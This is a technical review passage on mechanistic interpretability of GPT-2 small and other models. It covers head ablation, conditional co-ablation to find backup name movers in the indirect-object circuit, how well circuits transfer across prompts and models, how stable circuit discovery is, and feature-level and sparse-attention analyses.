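| Head | Published class | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
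| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.08 (12) | −0.02 (128) | −0.10 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 (5) | 0.54 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.00 (62) | 0.45 (7) | 0.45 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | 0.37 |

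Noising underestimates the effect of heads that write the answer. Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect in the model, but noising it causes a drop of only 0.29. By noising alone, 9.6 would look like one of the most harmful heads, although Wang and colleagues found that it copies the right name. Copy suppression is a likely reason for part of the gap. In a clean run, removing 9.9 also partly removes 10.7's suppression of the answer. In a corrupted run with ABC names, 10.7 has no "Mary" to attend to, so the output of 9.9 has almost its full effect.

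Denoising misses most of the heads that supply information to the name movers. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are in the top 26 when heads are ranked by noising, but only head 5.5 is when they are ranked by denoising. With ABC names, the corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so even a perfect signal about which name to avoid gives the name movers nothing useful to copy. Denoising these heads one at a time could therefore hardly reveal their role.

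A researcher who uses ABC prompts should therefore run both noising and denoising and compare their effects. A strong denoising effect with a much weaker noising effect suggests compensation or opposition elsewhere. The reverse suggests that the head needs other clean heads to have much effect. The AND and OR cases described earlier are the simplest examples, but real heads don't always fit them. Heads 8.6 and 10.7 both have positive interactions, though 8.6 helps the behaviour and 10.7 harms it.

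The effects behind these averages also varied widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs was larger than its average.

### Interactions between groups of heads

A single head's interaction doesn't identify the other heads on which it depends. To find them, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated pairs. Their cross-interaction is the extra damage from ablating A and B together:

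```
damage(A and B) = damage(A) + damage(B) + cross-interaction(A, B)
```

The value is positive if each head matters more once the other is gone, as when the two are substitutes, and negative if each matters less, as when one depends on the other's output. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head had negative values, which supports the order of steps in the published circuit. The strongest was −0.50, for heads 8.6 and 5.5.

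All eight pairs of a negative name mover and an S-inhibition head had positive cross-interactions. Because the negative name movers have negative effects, the positive sign means that a harmful head became less harmful, not that the two heads are substitutes. For example, the harm done by head 10.7 fell from 1.25 to 0.62 without head 8.6.

The same arithmetic applies to groups of heads, and it explains an odd result that Shi and colleagues found with edges. Replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with their outputs on ABC prompts lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing only the circuit heads caused the larger drop on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts can't explain the difference.

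| Heads ablated | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

With the circuit intact, the other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44. With the circuit ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52. Part of a large drop after ablating a circuit may therefore come from the remaining heads lowering the logit difference.

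Ablating pairs can also correct a published account of MLPs. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small has to complete a year with a later one, and earlier researchers described the first MLPs mostly as a chain. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.37 and ablating MLP 2 by 0.52, but ablating both lowered it by 1.11, more than the sum of the two. This suggests that the two MLPs partly substitute for each other, which the single ablations could not show.

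Interactions among three or more heads can matter even when ablating any pair of them appears harmless, but there are too many combinations to test them all.

### Conditional co-ablation

*Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids this search by identifying only the heads that matter more once a given set of heads is ablated. The researcher chooses this set, called the primary set. For IOI, it consists of the three name movers.

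1. Run the intact model on the prompts and save the logits of every token in the vocabulary at the last position.
2. Ablate each of the other 141 heads alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the primary set together and save the new logits as a second reference.
4. Keep the primary set ablated, ablate each of the other heads in turn, and record the change from this second reference.
5. Convert each change into a size, average over prompts, and subtract the size in step 2 from the size in step 4. Rank the heads by this growth.

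The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities p:

```
size = Σ_t p_t · (v_t − v̄)²        v̄ = Σ_t p_t · v_t

growth = size(change with the primary set removed) − size(change with it present)
```

Here v_t is the change in the logit of token t. A shift that is the same for all tokens has size zero, which is correct because it doesn't change any probability. The whole procedure takes 284 forward passes per prompt and doesn't require gradients or a designated right answer.

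The subtraction matters because a perfect backup can be undetectable in the intact model. Suppose the output is q + (1 − q) · b, where q is 1 while the primary set works and 0 when it is removed, and b is the output of a backup head, normally 1 and 0 when ablated. In the intact model, ablating the backup head changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b is zero, just as it would be for a useless head. Once the primary set is removed, ablating the backup head lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating a useless head still changes nothing.

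The change in a head's effect on the logits is the sum of all its interactions with the primary set, including those that involve several primary heads. The method measures only this sum, not the individual interactions.

The study scored several rankings by how well they separated the eight published backup heads from the other candidates.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Size of effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
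| AtP\* in the intact model (best gradient-based score) | 0.665 |
| Size of effect with the name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in AtP\* score | 0.938 |
| Growth in size of effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Attention from the last token to the indirect object | 0.96 |
| Change in direct contribution to the logit difference | 0.971 |

Comparing the two states clearly helps, whether the researcher measures effects exactly or estimates them from gradients. Mean and resample ablation gave slightly higher scores than the zero ablation used here. But if the researcher already knows that the backups should copy the indirect object, two simpler measures do at least as well, and one of them needs no ablation. The method is more useful when nobody knows what the backups should look like.

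The ranking is also less decisive than its AUC of 0.941 suggests. Its top eight heads include only four of the published backups, and its top twenty include six. Some of these misses may be correct, since three of the published backups hardly grew in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' test. The score can also miss real compensation because it ignores signs. For example, head 11.2's effect on the answer changes from −0.36 to +0.24, so the size of the effect shrinks even though the head now helps.

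A control shows that the result depends on which heads the researcher removes first. It used the 16 sets, out of 5,000 random sets of three heads, that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the logit difference and overall change in the output. When each of these was the primary set, the AUC averaged about 0.40. Removing three heads that disturb the model as much as the name movers do is therefore not enough to expose the backups.

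The study then added the top eight heads to a circuit without backups. It removed the name movers from the whole model and from the circuit, measured how much the logit difference fell in each case, and took the gap between the two drops as the circuit's incompleteness.

| Heads added to the circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Eight random heads | 0.50 |
| The published backups | 0.30 |
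| Top eight by growth | 0.24 |
| Top eight by effect after removal | 0.18 |

Choosing heads by growth halves the gap, and choosing heads with large effects after the removal closes it further. But the heads with large effects seem to be the wrong ones. Knocking them out together with the name movers gave a logit difference that was, on average, 1.71 away from the result of knocking out the published backups. The average distance was 0.99 for heads chosen by growth and 1.24 for random heads. The advantage of growth over random choice is therefore 0.25, which is modest compared with the original logit difference of 2.57.

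### Tests on other models and the choice of primary set

No other model has a published list of backup heads, so the study used induction to test eight further models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. In each model, the primary set was the four strongest induction heads on repeated random tokens. The study then removed these heads together with the ten heads that had grown most, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct token on new sequences.

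In all eight models this did more damage than removing ten random heads with the primary set, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22.5 times as much in Qwen2.5-7B. But removing the next ten induction heads instead did more damage in three of the models, and removing ten heads chosen by AtP\* did slightly more damage on average. The test also counts damage that removing these heads would have done with the primary set intact. It shows that the chosen heads matter for induction, but it is weak evidence that they are backups.

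A more direct test measured how much each head contributes to the repair by removing the primary set and holding that head at its original output. Growth correlated with this contribution in the expected direction in 11 of 12 combinations of primary set and prompt template, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

Conditional co-ablation cannot find the primary set, which is its main limit. A partial set can be enough, since removing one name mover gave an AUC of 0.94. Including irrelevant heads does more harm, and adding four of them to the name movers reduced the AUC to 0.74. Compensation can also hide heads that belong in the set, as when noising ranked head 9.6 near the bottom. Direct logit attribution or denoising is better for finding heads that write the answer, while noising is better for finding the heads that feed them. After finding backups, researchers can add them to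 the primary set and repeat the procedure to see whether another group takes over.

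## Checking the result on other prompts, models and units

Most of the tests so far used the same model and the same kind of prompt as the original search. If the 26 heads explain how GPT-2 small identifies an indirect object, the explanation should also predict what the model does with sentences that were not part of that search.

### New prompts

The three-step procedure discards every name that occurs twice, so it returns no name when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues wrote such prompts by inserting a sentence that mentions the indirect object again, such as "Mary had a good day", between the mention of the trip to the store and the mention of the gift. In a control, the inserted sentence mentioned the subject instead.

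| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that the extra sentence alone does not cause the errors. Knowing the circuit made it possible to predict which prompts would cause errors, but not how many, since the model still preferred the right name on about three prompts in four. The S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which the original prompts did not require. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

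They tested only the full model this way. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also tested the circuit on prompts with one or two extra mentions of the indirect object. The table gives the logit differences.

| Mentions of the indirect object | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
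| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit does better than the model on prompts that the circuit's supposed algorithm cannot solve. This counts against the circuit, because a faithful circuit should get worse when the model does.

Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the ablation, which replaces every path outside the circuit with its mean. On ordinary prompts only the subject's name is repeated, so the circuit includes paths into the duplicate-token heads from the second "John" but none from a second "Mary". When a prompt repeats both names, the ablation therefore removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated. The S-inhibition heads receive only the signal about "John" and the name movers copy "Mary", so the choice of which paths to keep in effect determines the circuit's answer.

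In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention about equally between the two repeated names. In the ablated model, it attends more than twice as strongly to "John". Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" in both models, which may explain why the full model usually still gets the answer right.

Restoring ten edges from the second "Mary" brought the circuit to 77% of the model's logit difference. With three mentions of the name, restoring 20 edges brought it to 79%. The enlarged circuits share 92% and 85% of their edges with the original, but Nainani and colleagues built them by adding to the original, so the overlap was bound to be high. New path patching searches on the altered prompts found the same heads, which is stronger evidence than the overlap. How the model chooses between two repeated names is less clear. Previous-token head 2.2 often favours whichever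 name comes first, and the model does better when that name is the indirect object.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested transfer on more tasks, using EAP-IG to select the top 5% of edges. One comparison in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used addition and entity binding, a task in which the model reads a list of boxes and their contents and has to name what is in one of them. Scores range from 0 (everything ablated) to 1 (the full model).

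| Prompts used in the search | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits found separately for addition and entity binding hardly transfer between the two tasks, but a search on mixed prompts finds one circuit that scores well on both. Of its edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A circuit's high score on varied prompts is therefore not evidence that the model uses the same mechanism for all of them.

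The same can happen within one task. The study used 32 variants of four tasks, including versions of IOI with three people, in the passive voice, or with letters instead of names. It found a circuit for each variant and tested that circuit on related variants in up to three models. Transfer counted as failed if the circuit scored worse on a related variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than the estimated noise.

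| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals are weak evidence about tasks in general. For IOI in GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs transferred in both directions. Transfer in only one direction may mean that one variant needs everything the other needs, plus something more. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are the best evidence for separate mechanisms.

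This result is compatible with the reuse that Nainani and colleagues found. They compared heads, while this study compared sets of edges, and two circuits can connect the same heads differently. The variants in this study also changed the sentences more than theirs did.

The study proposes grouping prompts by their edge scores before searching, so that each circuit covers one mechanism. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, the grouping largely separated the two variants, although the researchers had specified the number of groups. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than random grouping.

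Wu and colleagues found a sharper split when they computed a separate circuit for each prompt. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by template, with almost no overlap between the groups. They doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for a task, because there is no limit to the possible templates. A claim about a circuit should therefore name the templates it covers.

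### Fresh samples of the same prompts

Circuits can also differ because the search used a different sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for EAP-IG on IOI and two other tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They resampled each original dataset 100 times with replacement and repeated the search on each new dataset. On average, the edges shared by two circuits made up 56% of the edges found in at least one of them. If the two circuits are the same size, they share 72% of their edges.

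Part of the variation between prompts comes from the model. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was about half its mean. With gradient estimates, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would leave an error of about 5% in the first case and 10% or more in the second. Errors of this size hardly matter for the strongest edges, but they can change which of the many edges near the cutoff enter the circuit.

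The circuits also depended on the method's settings. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven variants of the method gave IOI circuits that overlapped with the median circuit by 7% to 100%. However, these circuits were tiny, with sizes from 3 to 12, and gave a different answer from the model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Even in the resampling experiment, the average disagreement was 44%. The results show that the search is unstable, but not how much circuits would vary if they reproduced the model well.

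New datasets from the same broader distribution gave more similar circuits, with an average overlap of 79%. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 80% over at least 100 resamples. They also note that this measure counts every edge equally, so it could hide a stable core among edges that vary. One way to isolate such a core is to analyse only the heads that several searches selected consistently, as *Induction Meets Biology* does.

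Wu and colleagues argue that a better estimate removes some of the instability. As the input moves from corrupted to clean, EAP-IG gives the gradient at every step the same weight, although an activation may move a long way in one step and hardly at all in another. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by the actual movement:

```
EAP-IG:  (total change in activation) × (average gradient over all steps)
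CEAP:    sum over steps of (gradient at the step) × (change in activation in the step)
```

An invented example with two edges shows how equal weights can reverse a ranking. In this example, t increases in many small steps from 0 (the corrupted prompt) to 1 (the clean prompt).

| Edge | Activation | Contribution to the measure | True effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | t² | the activation squared | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
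| B | t | 0.8 times the activation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Patching edge A has a larger effect than patching edge B, but EAP-IG ranks edge B first. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks edges correctly whenever their contributions add up, whereas EAP-IG sometimes ranks them wrongly in this case. On samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, and were about as faithful. Wu and colleagues also consider most of the variation in faithfulness between prompts harmless. But no estimator can remove the variation that Méloux and colleagues found with exact patching.

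### More than one sufficient circuit

A larger sample reduces noise, but it can't single out one circuit if several satisfy the criteria equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given standard. They trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

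Méloux and colleagues found that many subnetworks reproduced the output perfectly, and that a single subnetwork allowed several consistent interpretations of its neurons. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. XOR can be computed, for example, as "either input but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both candidates passed every intervention test, each in several places in the network. The researchers leave open whether the lack of a unique explanation is a problem. It may not matter for predicting or controlling a network, but understanding how the network works may require stricter criteria.

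These networks have no attention heads, but Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same phenomenon in GPT-2, which does. They trained a mask to select a small set of edges that solves IOI when all other edges are set to zero, then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing edges from the first.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy of the circuit | Accuracy of the model without the circuit |
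|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

Accuracy here means preferring the indirect object to the subject, so guessing would give 50%. The two circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. Over 20 searches, the set of edges common to all circuits kept shrinking. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with only three edges, none of which was indispensable. This circuit can't contain the published mechanism, whose shortest route runs through three heads in a row and so needs four edges.

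Removing circuit A reduces accuracy to chance, even though more than 90% of circuit B's edges remain (last column of the table). So either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or B works only when most of the model is ablated. In both cases, B is not an independent mechanism that works alongside A in the intact model. This makes it hard to accept Chen and colleagues' conclusion that each discovered circuit is one valid realisation among many, and that this redundancy is part of how the model normally works. If they were right, the alternatives would not need an ablation to activate them, as the backup heads do.

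The result is still a serious reason to be cautious about sufficiency tests. With about 32,000 edges to choose from, training can find many subgraphs that solve the task, including ones the model may not use. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) presents the result as abundant evidence that models perform one task through several distinct circuits. Supporting this claim would require showing that each circuit also contributes when the others are running.

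### Other tasks

Researchers can also check whether the same heads do the same work in another task. Merullo and colleagues compared IOI in GPT-2 medium with a task called Colored Objects. The prompt starts with a solved example, then lists three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Because of the solved example, the model always answers with one of the three colours, but it picks the right one only 49.6% of the time.

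Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits by path patching and kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both. In each task, duplicate-token and induction heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads copy the answer. The circuits differ in how the first group affects the second. In IOI, inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects, three "content gatherer" heads use information from the question to direct the movers to the answer. When they blocked these heads' attention from the last token to the relevant words of the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to chance. The same intervention on random heads from these layers left it at 49.9%.

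The inhibition heads were active in Colored Objects too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that this part of the circuit behaved as it does in IOI. This raised accuracy to 93.7% and changed the mover heads as expected from the IOI circuit. Unlike the overlap figure, this result doesn't depend on a cutoff for what counts as an important head. It shows what the heads can do with an ideal signal, which the model doesn't produce itself.

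The two tasks are similar because both require choosing one of several earlier words. Merullo and colleagues note that the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads or behaviours with the IOI circuit, so we should not expect high overlap between arbitrary pairs of tasks.

### Other models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The same types of head appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. The heads filling a role sometimes changed during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. A finding about name movers can therefore apply to many versions of a model, even if head 9.9 fills that role in only one of them.

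*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023), which introduced the term "content gatherer", studied multiple-choice questions in the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. Logit attribution, attention patterns and activation patching all worked at that size and led to a small set of heads that promote the letter of the right answer. A feature such as "second item in a list" explained much of these heads' behaviour when the answers had ordinary labels, but only part of it when the labels were random letters. Finding the important heads in a large model may therefore be easier than explaining what they do.

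In newer open models, there is better evidence that types of head recur than that whole circuits do. Induction heads appear even in models trained on proteins instead of text. *Induction Meets Biology* studied how ESM-3 and ESM-C fill in a hidden amino acid when a stretch of the protein occurs twice. It analysed 149 of ESM-3's 1,152 heads. Of these, 99 attend at fixed distances, 43 favour certain amino acids, and the remaining 7 are induction heads, which attend to the matching position in the other copy.

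The protein circuit for approximate repeats also worked well on exact ones, but the circuits for exact repeats did not fully recover performance on approximate ones. The approximate-repeat circuit is larger, and seems to contain a shared mechanism plus some extra steps.

Whole circuits have proved harder to transfer or reproduce. In the data-driven study, circuits transferred in both directions for only three of the 14 pairs of IOI variants in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Méloux and colleagues found that their circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small. The Llama and Qwen models have at most 8 billion parameters and date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the much larger open models of 2026.

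### Heads, features or groups of heads

All these comparisons treat the head as the unit, but heads and jobs don't always match one to one. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 copy the next token of a repeated random sequence, but in IOI they supply a position. Head 10.7 seemed to suppress names, but a study of ordinary text showed that it suppresses copying in general. Four S-inhibition heads share one job in IOI, and none of them can redirect the answer alone.

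An alternative is to follow features, the directions in the residual stream that stand for one concept each. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic split a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features. If the stream at each position is a sum of feature directions d, each multiplied by its strength f, the score before scaling is

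```
score(i, j) = Σ_a Σ_b  f_a(i) · f_b(j) · (d_aᵀ W_QK d_b)
```

where a runs over the features at the attending position i and b over those at the attended position j. Suppose that a name mover's score in the IOI sentence came from two such pairs:

| Feature at "to" | Feature at the attended name | Score for "Mary" | Score for "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name should come next | This is a name | 4 | 4 |
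| Avoid the second name | This is the second name | 0 | −6 |
| Sum | | 4 | −2 |

If these are the scores that enter the softmax, the head attends about 400 times as strongly to "Mary" as to "John". The second pair accounts for the whole difference, which we could not see from the attention pattern alone. Different pairs may be active in the same head on other text, so this method can separate the head's different functions.

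What the heads move can be divided in a similar way. With the attention patterns fixed, the effect of feature a at position j on feature b at position i is a sum over heads:

```
effect = Σ_h  A^h_ij · (r_bᵀ W_OV^h d_a)
```

Here r_b is the direction that activates feature b. If ten heads each contribute a tenth of the effect, removing any one does little, but the connection can still be identified from the sum of their contributions.

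This approach has drawbacks. The features come from an additional network that only approximates the model's activations, so part of every score remains unexplained. The number of feature pairs also grows quickly. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out that a single connection between features often runs through dozens of attention components, which makes the graphs hard to read.

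They propose to change the model instead. Their method trains an existing model further, with a gate on every attention weight that is either open or closed:

```
gate_ij = 1 with probability sigmoid(q_i · k_j), otherwise 0
output at position i = Σ_j gate_ij · A_ij · v_j

minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ target
```

The training algorithm closes more gates while the loss is below the target and pushes less hard to close them when the loss rises above it. A closed gate blocks the connection completely, which an ordinary softmax cannot do because it can make attention weights small but never exactly zero.

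| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Attention connections still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets, so the models became only slightly worse. For GPT-2, the figure amounts to fewer than ten active connections per head on texts of 64 tokens.

Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuits that account for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. In the sparse models, these circuits had up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, the heads that remained in the sparse GPT-2 showed the attention pattern of induction heads.

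However, the smaller circuit explains the sparse model, and the extra training may have changed the mechanism while preserving the behaviour. Applying the result to the original GPT-2 would require showing that the same heads have the same functions there. The method also may not make different templates share a circuit. Wu and colleagues tried another form of sparse training for that purpose and found no strong evidence that it worked.

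Heads are still worth studying. They are part of the architecture, so researchers can remove one exactly without first training another network to define it. Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small is also the same object in every study, whereas two sets of features may divide the same activations differently. Adjusting four whole heads was enough to repair the model's performance on the Colored Objects task. Even with a graph of features, researchers still need the heads to explain how information moves between tokens.

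The researcher can choose the unit based on the evidence about each head. If a head behaves differently on two kinds of prompt, its features or the singular components of its OV matrix may separate the two functions. If several heads matter only together, the researcher can treat them as one node and test them as a group.
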